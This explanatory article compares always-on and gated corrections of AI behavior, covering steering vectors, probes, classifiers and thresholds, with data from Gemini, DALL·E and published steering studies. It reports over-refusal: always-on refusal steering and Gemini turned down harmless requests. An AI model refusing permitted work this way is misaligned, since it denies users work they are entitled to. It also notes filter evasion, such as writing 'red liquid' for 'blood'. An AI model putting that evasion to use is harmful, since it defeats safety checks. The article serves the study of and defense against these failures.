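# Conditional and Always-On Corrections in AI Behavior Control

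## Two ways to correct a model's behavior

Developers of AI models often want to change one behavior and leave the rest of the model alone. A company may want its chatbot to stop explaining how to make a nerve agent but keep teaching chemistry, or its image generator to stop drawing every doctor as a white man. Developers can design such a change to act on every input, or only when a detector finds the subject or situation they had in mind. Both designs appear in methods as different as arithmetic on a model's internal state and text filters.

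Google encountered this difference in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people three weeks after introducing the feature. Requests for historical scenes had been producing pictures such as racially diverse Nazis. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that the chatbot had been rewriting users' prompts to make the images more diverse. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, described the same fault but referred to "tuning" rather than rewritten prompts. The aim was reasonable, because a person who asks for football players or someone walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a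 particular historical setting.

From here on, a *correction* means any deliberate change to a model or its surroundings meant to alter one behavior. An *always-on correction* acts on every input. A *conditional correction* acts only when a *gate* detects the target concept or context. The gate decides whether or how strongly the correction applies. The *scope* of a correction is the set of inputs it is supposed to act on. Google's tuning was supposed to act on open-ended requests for pictures of people, but it affected many more requests than that, so among requests for people it behaved much like an always-on correction.

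OpenAI had faced the same problem earlier and had used a conditional correction. The company announced a fix for its image generator DALL·E 2 on July 18, 2022, the news site ForkLog reported. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applies when a prompt describes a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". The system then adds a particular race and gender to the prompt, a spokesperson told New Scientist in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It should leave a request for a white veterinarian unchanged.

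Conditional corrections can also fail because the condition is applied too broadly or too narrowly. DALL·E 3 also rewrote prompts only if they were too vague, but OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that early builds overcorrected, at times adding people to scenes or giving human features to things that were not human. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found too little correction in 20 DALL·E images for the prompt "a successful person", which lacked the diversity that such an open request should produce. The images alone don't show whether the system failed to flag the prompt or added wording that was too weak. At Google, Raghavan conceded that Gemini had begun refusing harmless prompts that it misread as sensitive. The company started to bring back pictures of people that August, which Google's *New in Gemini* attributes to technical improvements and better evaluation sets.

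### From prompt to output

Corrections can act at several points between a prompt and an answer. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in a language model. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 40 layers and uses a list of 5,120 numbers for each token. The list that the model computes for a token at a given layer is called an *activation*. Each layer changes the activations according to its *weights*, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Each layer also combines its result with what it received, so information builds up from layer to layer. The model uses the last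 layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process to get the next token.

Activation steering acts in the middle of this path. Researchers usually add a direction, called a *steering vector*, to the activations to push the model toward or away from a behavior. They typically compute this vector as the difference between the average activations on examples that show the behavior and on examples that do not. Some researchers instead use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that decomposes activations into many learned features, called latents, each active on few inputs. They can then set a latent to a chosen number, which is called *clamping*.

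Model editing and unlearning act on the model's weights or on components that developers build around them. Editing replaces one fact with another, such as the name of a head of government after an election. Unlearning aims to remove material. The developer draws up a *forget set*, whose content the model should lose, and a *retain set*, on which performance should stay the same. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and put a check in front of the model that catches the relevant questions. Filtering acts on text going into or coming out of the model. A filter may refuse a request or use a *fallback*, which hands the flagged request to another, usually weaker, model.

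### When a correction acts and what it does

A correction has two parts, when it acts and what it does, and Lee and colleagues gave each its own vector. Their condition vector captures the pattern that a class of prompts, such as harmful ones, produces in the activations. Their behavior vector pushes the model toward refusing. While the model runs, the software compares the current activation with the condition vector and adds the behavior vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. With the behavior vector alone, a small Qwen model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. With both vectors, it answered that question and still declined to write a story romanticizing suicide.

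Developers can change the condition and keep the action, or the reverse. "Refuse if the input is about hate speech" and "refuse if the input is not about legal advice" share an action and differ only in the condition. The action can also be adjustable. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first decides whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. The system intervenes only if it does, trying up to five steering strengths and keeping the smallest one that meets set criteria for a changed response.

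A gate can be a similarity check of this kind, a list of banned words, or a *probe*, which is a small classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. A gate's *hit rate* is the share of in-scope inputs on which it fires, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of out-of-scope inputs on which it fires. An always-on correction is equivalent to a gate with both rates at 100 percent, because it applies to every input.

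### From always on to an external block

The two designs are the ends of a range. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, show this for steering with a single formula:

new activation = h + α · g · v

Here h is the activation at the current token, v is the steering vector, and α is a strength that the developer sets. Together, v and α determine what the correction does. The gate g, a number between 0 and 1, determines when it applies.

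If g is always 1, the correction is always on. If g rises with how strongly the activation expresses the concept, the correction is graded and shrinks toward nothing where the concept is absent. If g can only be 0 or 1, the correction is a switch, which the software can set once per token or once per prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a per-token switch, a form of steering that rotates an activation only when it already points toward the target feature. A per-prompt switch makes one decision and holds it for the whole answer. An external block also makes a yes-or-no decision, but it uses a separate program that checks a whole prompt or output and can return a refusal instead. The formula doesn't cover this case because nothing is added to an activation.

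The order is partly a convenience, because how finely a gate adjusts steering strength and how often it decides can vary separately. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) mentions a controller network that picks a graded strength but uses it for every token of the input. The gate in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) takes its measurement at the last token of the prompt. It leaves steering at full strength for prompts that resemble the examples used to build the steering vector, weakens it linearly as the resemblance drops, and disables it for prompts unlike any of them. Fereidouni and colleagues decide separately for each number in a token's activation, and shift only those that currently look more like the unwanted concept than like its opposite.

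An always-on correction applies everywhere, but its effect can vary from token to token. An instruction at the top of a prompt, for example, is present for the whole answer, yet Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that this kind of prompting changes activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

### Two distinctions that are easily confused with this one

A correction can be always on or conditional whether it is made in the weights or at runtime, as the model answers. Adding the same vector at every token is a runtime correction with no condition. A change to the weights is always present, but its contribution at a layer is the product of the change and the incoming activation, and that product can be large for one input and close to zero for another.

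The two routes are also mathematically similar. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared a small change to the weights of a standard layer component with a small change to the activations entering it. The effects on the output had the same form except for one extra term from the weights, which steering can account for if it is applied after the component. Their trained version of steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average, while training 0.04 percent as many parameters. The equivalence is only approximate because a layer component adds the result of its computation to its input. Retraining the weights changes only that result, while steering applied afterward shifts the sum.

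The two ways differ in practice mostly in how easily a developer can undo the correction. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) call this reversibility in *From Weights to Activations*, and note that fine-tuning is hard to reverse, while methods that leave the weights unchanged are easy to undo.

The other distinction is whether a correction is made inside the model, in its weights or activations, or outside it, in the surrounding text and programs. Corrections in each of these three places (weights, activations, or outside the model) can be conditional or always-on, which gives six combinations. A conditional change to the weights is the awkward case, because ordinary training doesn't add a separate component that checks the condition. The condition exists only in the training examples, and the model may or may not learn it.

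OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a model only partly learned to limit a behavior to the condition under which it was rewarded. OpenAI had trained its models for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, using a reward that applied only under that personality's prompt. The reward happened to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so the habit was concentrated where the reward had applied. During training, though, creature mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause. OpenAI added a standing written instruction against mentioning the creatures when that model is used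 in Codex, its coding tool, which is an always-on correction applied from outside the model.

| Where the correction sits | Always on | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights (inside) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Nearest case: a reward tied to one personality, which spread beyond it (OpenAI) |
| At runtime, inside | A steering vector added at every token | A steering vector added only after a condition is met (Lee and colleagues) |
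| At runtime, outside | A standing instruction in Codex (OpenAI) | Classifiers that check prompts and finished images in DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) |

Real products mix these approaches. When DALL·E 3's image classifier flags a sexually suggestive picture, the system can rerun the prompt with a special flag that steers the image model away from such content as it draws. A classifier outside the image model thus triggers a correction inside it. The rule about vague prompts combines the approaches differently. OpenAI tried having a second model rewrite prompts, which raised the score on its own test of desired behavior from 64.0 to 75.3. It launched without that step, partly because of the delay, and relied on standing instructions to ChatGPT. These instructions are always present, but whether they apply depends on how ChatGPT reads each request.

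### Four yardsticks

A *side effect* is a change in behavior or ability that the correction was not meant to cause. Ostermann and colleagues call the absence of side effects specificity. Fereidouni and colleagues measured side effects by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts ordinary text (here, sentences from Wikipedia), and by the probability that the model gives to correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They repeated both measurements over a range of steering strengths. The range matters because a correction too weak to change anything also has no side effects, so a fair comparison sets side effects against how much of the unwanted behavior is gone.

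*Resistance to evasion* is how well a correction holds when someone wants the old behavior back. Testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 found that they could write "red liquid" in a prompt in place of "blood", a substitution that classifiers can miss if they look only at the prompt. Other corrections can be turned off without any such workaround. For example, OpenAI itself published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, which is harmless only because a model that talks about goblins isn't dangerous, as one that helps with nerve agents would be.

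*Auditability* is whether people other than the developer can find out that a correction exists and when it has taken effect. Codex users can read the file that contains the instruction. When OpenAI first announced the DALL·E 2 fix, New Scientist noted that the company gave no details of what it had changed or how the changes worked. A steering vector is even harder for a user to notice because it adds no words to the conversation.

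The last yardstick is *behavior in new contexts*, or what a correction does on inputs its designers did not foresee. It overlaps with what Ostermann and colleagues call generalization, the ability to apply a learned adjustment in settings absent from training. More generalization is not always better. A model should still refuse to help with nerve agents when the request is translated into another language, but a preference for varied groups of people should not extend to German soldiers in the 1930s.

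## How a gate decides, and what its mistakes cost

Most gates compute a score for how strongly an input resembles the target concept, then fire if the score passes a threshold. The threshold determines which mistakes they make. Some gates compute the score from the model's own activations and others from the text, and this choice largely determines how much compute they take to run.

### Five kinds of gate

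The simplest gate inside a model is the similarity check that Lee and colleagues use. They derived their condition vector from 4,050 synthetic harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. At a chosen layer, the software projects the current activation onto this vector, then measures the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection, which depends only on direction. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate checks layer 7 and fires when the similarity is below 0.048. A low value can signal harm because layers can represent the same condition in different directions. An automatic search therefore picks the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as a match.

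A probe also uses activations, but it learns its weights from labeled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The most basic version multiplies each token's activation by a list of learned weights, adds up the products and averages the sums over the prompt. A standard formula turns the average into a number between 0 and 1, and the gate fires if this number exceeds the threshold. But a short harmful request inside a long harmless document barely changes the average. The probe that the team selected for further tests instead computes weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Fereidouni and colleagues note that a probe's score can also set the strength of a graded correction.

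Probes can run while the model is still writing, but this makes them harder to train. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at Anthropic on whole conversations labeled harmful or harmless. A harmful conversation may begin innocently, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that opening as suspicious. The researchers gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also smoothed the scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd token can't stop an answer.

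A gate can also run the activation through an SAE's encoder and check the value of one latent. Training the SAE requires no labeled examples, but someone has to find the latent that matches the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, turned latents into classifiers for whole texts by measuring the share of tokens on which a latent is active and comparing it with a threshold.

Retrieval gates work on text. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) store each correction as a short text, such as a question about who the UK prime minister is, followed by the new answer. A small network converts the incoming question and every stored correction into lists of numbers called embeddings. The closer two embeddings are, the higher the estimated probability that the question falls within that correction's scope. If the highest probability reaches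 0.5, another small model answers using the stored text; otherwise, the original model answers. Questions that look relevant to a correction but fall outside its scope are difficult. After a correction about the ship USS Lawrence, for example, a question about the USS Sumner has almost the same wording but should still get the old answer.

The last kind of gate is a separate classifier model that reads the text and returns a flag or a score. Anthropic's version reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, always together with the prompt. Because a classifier needs only text, it can guard a model whose activations the developer can't see.

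| Gate | What goes in | What comes out | When it can act | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a direction | Activation at one layer | A similarity | On the prompt or during the answer | Negligible |
| Probe | Activations at one or more layers | A probability | On the prompt or during the answer | Negligible |
| SAE latent | Activation at one layer | The latent's value, usually zero | On the prompt or during the answer | Small for one latent, more if the SAE must compute all of them |
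| Retrieval | Text of the prompt | The best-matching correction and a probability | Before the answer | A small embedding model and one comparison per stored correction |
| Separate classifier | Text of the prompt, the answer or both | A flag or a score | Before, during or after the answer | A second model |

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A developer could use one direction both to detect when a correction is needed and to make it. The gate would fire when the activation points along that direction, and the correction would add or subtract it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the two jobs separately on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In the detection test, each method had to tell whether a text contained a given concept. Linear probes and the difference between average activations ranked near the top, and SAE latents did much worse.

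The steering ranking was very different. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. On the larger model at layer 20, prompting the model to include the concept scored 1.075. Two fine-tuning methods, LoReFT and LoRA, scored 0.777 and 0.602. ReFT-r1, a method from the same team that learns a single direction, scored 0.630. The difference between averages scored 0.322 and SAE latents 0.191. Linear probes, which had been among the best detectors, were near the bottom.

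Jørgensen and Hansen point to a likely reason. Some of the weights that best separate two groups of activations may only cancel out unrelated signals rather than represent the concept itself. Those weights help a classifier but are useless or harmful when the software adds them to an activation.

SAE latents show the same split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored latents on how well they track words in the input and on how much they promote words in the output. Few latents scored high on both. Latents in early layers mostly detected input words, while those in late layers mostly influenced the output. One latent in layer 8 responded reliably to the word "primary", but at high strength it made the model repeat "school" over and over. Another, in layer 22, made the model write fluent sentences about hair. The words that activated it most had nothing to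 do with hair, so it would be useless as a gate for that topic.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test using only latents with a strong effect on output. The SAE score at layer 20 rose from 0.191 to 0.546, but part of this gain came from differences in their setup, which reached 0.293 without any latent selection.

In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched latents to users' topic tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, although prompting was still better. The method failed on Llama 3.1 8B. The result also depends on labeled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. It covers only concepts for which the search found a good latent, and a developer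 who needs to correct a particular behavior can't choose the concept that way.

The rebuttal tested steering, so it doesn't change the findings on detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that classifiers built from SAE latents sometimes beat simpler ones on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain.

The evidence therefore favors building the gate and the correction separately and testing each on its own task. For example, Mitchell and colleagues trained their retrieval gate separately from the model that supplies the corrected answers. Based on the AxBench rankings, it would be sensible to combine a probe that decides when to act with an added instruction that changes the answer.

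### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a gate's threshold catches more in-scope inputs but triggers more false alarms. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that models balance missed harm against false alarms very differently. Hu gave 13 models the same roughly 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and asked which to flag. Llama 3.1 8B missed 8 percent of the harmful items and flagged 85 percent of the harmless ones, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54 percent of the harmful items and flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones. Models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful items outside the categories they were designed for.

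Developers often choose the threshold that maximizes F1, a measure that combines the hit rate with the share of firings that are correct. Lee and colleagues did so on data in which half the prompts were harmful. But Jørgensen and Hansen note that F1 depends heavily on how common in-scope inputs are. A gate with a 95 percent hit rate and a 0.5 percent false alarm rate has an F1 of 0.97 if half of all inputs are in scope, but 0.27 if only one in a thousand is. A threshold chosen to maximize F1 on balanced data will therefore usually make the gate fire too readily in real use. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) recommends comparing hit rates at a fixed, small false alarm rate, because companies run these systems at such a rate.

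Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the threshold more explicitly, by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. False alarms on ordinary prompts got the highest weight because attacks are rare, so even a small false alarm rate affects many people.

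A threshold that gives a 0.5 percent false alarm rate on test data may give a higher rate in use. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) address the part of this problem caused by a limited test sample. Their method, conformal calibration, sets the threshold from the scores of known legitimate inputs and allows for the sample's size. In a test on email where 2 percent of messages were malicious, it avoided 25 unnecessary reviews per 10,000 messages. Its guarantee holds only if future legitimate inputs resemble those in the sample. The researchers also found that some language models returned only 10 or 11 different scores, which leaves few places to put a threshold.

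### What a gate costs to run

Gates that use activations need little extra computation because the model has already computed them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

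The cheaper gate can perform about as well as the more expensive one. In Google's tests, the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each missed 8.58 percent of short attack prompts. The probe raised more false alarms on ordinary coding prompts (0.7 percent against 0.3 percent) but fewer on harmless security questions (6.7 percent against 14.1 percent).

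Separate classifiers can also become cheaper. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found that a small model labeling a text in one pass could match a one-billion-parameter model that first writes out its reasoning, at about a hundredth of the cost per call.

Developers can combine a gate that uses little compute with one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash if the score is in between. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Gemini gave a lower average error than either gate alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

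Anthropic has used a gate to reduce the computing its classifiers need. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its first system added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer system, a probe monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the combined system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues reported that it used 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check.

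### When a gate is worth its mistakes

Whether to use a gate at all depends on how its errors compare with the side effects of correcting everything. A simple model makes the comparison explicit:

- p is the share of inputs that are in scope.
- H is the harm from an in-scope input that goes uncorrected.
- e is the share of that harm that the correction removes.
- c is the side-effect cost of correcting an out-of-scope input.
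- t is the hit rate and f the false alarm rate.
- k is the cost of running the gate on one input.

The expected loss per input is then:

always-on correction: pH(1 − e) + (1 − p)c

gated correction: pH(1 − te) + (1 − p)fc + k

The first term in each line is the harm that remains, and the second is the loss from side effects. A gate leaves more harm because it misses some inputs, but it reduces side effects to a fraction f of what an always-on correction would cause. The gated correction has the lower loss when pHe(1 − t) + k is less than (1 − p)(1 − f)c.

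This example uses a million requests and invented values of p = 0.1 percent, t = 95 percent, f = 0.5 percent, e = 0.9 and k = 0. Of the 1,000 in-scope requests, the gate catches 950 and misses 50. It also fires on 4,995 of the 999,000 out-of-scope requests, so only about 16 percent of its firings are correct.

The gated correction still has a lower total loss than the always-on correction unless H is more than about 22,000 times c. The total loss is 100H + 999,000c for the always-on correction and 145H + 4,995c for the gated one, so the gate lets through an extra 45H of harm but avoids 994,005c of side effects. Doing nothing would produce a loss of 1,000H. The gated correction improves on that once H exceeds about 6 times c, while the always-on correction does so only once H exceeds 1,110 times c. If H is 1,000 times c, correcting every request is slightly worse than correcting none, while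 the gated correction reduces the loss from correcting none by 85 percent. At that ratio, the gated correction would still be better than the always-on one if running the gate added any loss up to about 0.95c per request.

Both H and c depend on the correction as well as the subject. Refusing every request would make a chatbot useless, so c is large for refusals and they need a gate. A correction that other users would hardly notice has a tiny c. If it also prevents serious harm, H can easily exceed 22,000 times c, and the developer should leave it on all the time.

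The formulas also imply that lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the hit rate rises by more than (1 − p)c/(pHe) for each unit increase in the false alarm rate. Google's weights of 50 and 5 reflect a judgment about this kind of ratio.

The example assumes that the hit rate, t, stays fixed, but it can fall as new kinds of input arrive. At a hit rate of 50 percent, the point at which the always-on correction becomes the better choice drops from about 22,000 to about 2,200 times c. The example also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to get past the gate. An attacker who finds a wording that the gate misses can reuse it, so the hit rate on the most dangerous requests may be far below the average. Even without an attacker, the average can be misleading if the gate tends to miss the worst cases.

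The example also assumes that the correction works equally well in both designs. A developer who applies a correction to every input may have to weaken it to keep side effects tolerable, which lowers e and favors the gate. But a gate that fires halfway through an answer may remove less of the harm, because the user has already seen part of the answer.

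## Steering activations on every input or only when a condition holds

With activation steering, researchers can compare the two designs directly by adding the same vector to the same model with and without a gate. Gated steering worked better in most of these comparisons, but always-on steering worked better in some, and on one small model it beat a well-known conditional method by a wide margin.

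### Making and adding a steering vector

Researchers start with pairs of texts that differ in the target behavior and in as little else as possible. To get a vector for refusal, Lee and colleagues made 10,000 contrasting pairs by combining 100 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain dark matter", with 100 typical openings for a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and for a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"). They ran the pairs through the model and recorded the average activation over the tokens of each opening at each layer.

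The simplest way to turn such recordings into a vector is subtraction:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation over the examples of refusing, and μ⁻ is the average over the examples of complying. Both groups contain the same instructions, so whatever "dark matter" contributes to the activations largely cancels out, leaving a direction that leads from complying to refusing. Lee and colleagues instead centered the activations and took the line along which the centered activations vary most. The two methods give nearly the same line if the pairs differ mainly in the behavior.

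While the model answers, the software replaces the activation h at one or more layers:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. The vector αv does not depend on the activation h, so it is the same for a question about the euro as for a request for a story that romanticizes suicide. This is why the small Qwen model in Lee and colleagues' example refused both.

α must be large enough to change the output but small enough not to degrade it. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open models that were summarizing chats, news articles and scientific papers. At moderate strengths, the sentiment of the summaries rose and fell smoothly with α. Above about 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the steering direction, such as good news that the article didn't contain. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector.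 Larger models tolerated stronger steering. The researchers attribute these failures to activations moving outside the range that the model normally produces, where the later layers no longer work properly.

### What an always-on vector changes elsewhere

Side effects appear well before the text breaks down. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) is the most systematic study of them so far. The team built a vector for each of 67 behaviors, from conciseness to refusal, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behavior they were built for. For each of these, the team found the range of strengths that left the text intact, then sampled answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within it. A separate model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. The slope of a behavior's score against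 steering strength shows how much the vector affects that behavior.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of a steering vector and an untargeted behavior showed a significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviors that it was not meant to change. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, a vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviors. The median significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, but well above the roughly 0.007 points produced by random directions. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64 percent of the variation.

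Comparing the directions of two vectors is a poor way to predict these effects. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached only 23 percent. Similarity to the refusal vector had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a developer cannot assume that a vector nearly perpendicular to it will leave refusal unchanged.

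Part of the reason is that the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, but steering toward A often affects B differently than steering toward B affects A. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases, so a symmetric measure must get one of the two wrong. The team's forecasting method estimates how a change to the activations carries through the layers, using only text from the unsteered model. For the largest effects it predicted, it got the sign right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. These forecasts can help a developer decide what to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace testing.

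Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at side effects that bear on safety. They used five steering methods to make three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and then tested them on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square change in score over all datasets outside the target:

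entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring keeps gains and losses from canceling out. Social behaviors such as flattering the user, along with moral and political judgments, changed most, while reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percent. Some changes had no obvious link to the target. For example, steering against one type of hallucination shifted Gemma 2 2B toward left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B toward right-leaning ones.

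A developer could also just put an instruction in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers used each method to work a given concept into the model's answers, scored how clearly the concept appeared from 0 to 2, and plotted that score against the average of eleven side effects, including those on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation method made the concept clearer than prompting did without also causing larger side effects.

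A-PSR, a version of the approach that Heyman and Vandeputte developed to imitate prompting, was the strongest method on concept expression. On English prompts to the 2B model, it raised the concept score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But relevance to the user's instruction, also scored from 0 to 2, fell by 0.48 points with A-PSR and 0.11 with prompting. The plain difference of averages did badly on both measures, raising the concept score by 0.31 and lowering relevance by 0.27. The ranking depends somewhat on how one weighs eleven very different side effects. Yang and colleagues weighted them equally, and individual methods beat prompting on some of them.

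A-PSR already varies its strength from token to token, so variable strength alone doesn't remove the trade-off. It has no separate check for whether a request calls for the concept, and the benchmark kept steering on during exam questions where the concept was irrelevant. The comparison therefore covers only always-on steering and doesn't show what would happen if a gate turned steering off for those questions.

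### CAST: one check per prompt

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the 2024 method of Lee and colleagues, adds such a check to the basic formula:

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The term sim(h, proj_c h) is the similarity check from the previous section, between the activation and its projection onto the condition vector c. The function f is 1 if the similarity falls on the chosen side of the threshold and 0 otherwise. In use, the method works as follows:

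1. The developer collects prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't, and averages the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. The main line of variation between the two groups becomes c. This is the same recipe as for v, except that the contrast lies in the prompts and not in the answers.
2. An automatic search then sets the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison.
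3. When a user sends a prompt, the model processes all of it in one pass before it writes anything. The software checks the condition during this pass only.
4. If the condition holds, the software adds v at the chosen layers for every token of the answer. If not, the model runs unchanged.

Checking once per prompt takes almost no compute, but any mistake affects the whole answer. A false alarm can make the model refuse a harmless question. If the prompt looks harmless, steering stays off even when the answer becomes harmful.

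Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always on | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
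| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3 to 83.3 percent on harmful prompts, and only from 1.0 to 2.4 percent on harmless ones. The always-on vector refused 98.0 percent of the harmful prompts but also 91.8 percent of the harmless ones, which would make the model useless as an assistant. Compared with always-on steering, though, CAST's condition lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7 to 16 percentage points in six of the seven models. The exception, Qwen 1.5 32B, already refused most harmful prompts without steering.

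These figures allow a rough estimate of the gate's own error rates, if we assume that the vector, when it acts, has the same effect on prompts the gate flags as on those it misses. For Hermes 2 Pro, the hit rate is then about (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3), or 81 percent, and the same calculation for harmless prompts gives a false alarm rate of about 1.5 percent. These rates look excellent in a test where nearly half of the prompts are harmful, but if only one request in a thousand were harmful, as in the previous section's example, a million requests would produce about 810 hits and 15,000 false alarms.

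The results date from 2024, and the models were small even then. The test was also fairly easy, because its prompts closely resembled the data used to build the condition vector. The harmful prompts in that data were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench questions, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. A harmless question that shares vocabulary with harmful requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons, would be a harder test.

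A developer also has to retune the gate for each model. Good thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro were between 0 and 0.1, but the best harmfulness thresholds for Zephyr were between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding examples soon stops helping, because the method relies on distinctions the model already makes internally. Conditions are easy to combine, though. The software can make the model refuse if a prompt matches either hate speech or legal advice, with a separate layer and threshold for each, or it can reverse a comparison so that the model refuses everything outside one subject. But when Lee and colleagues removed refusals for some subjects and added them for others, the added refusals became less reliable.

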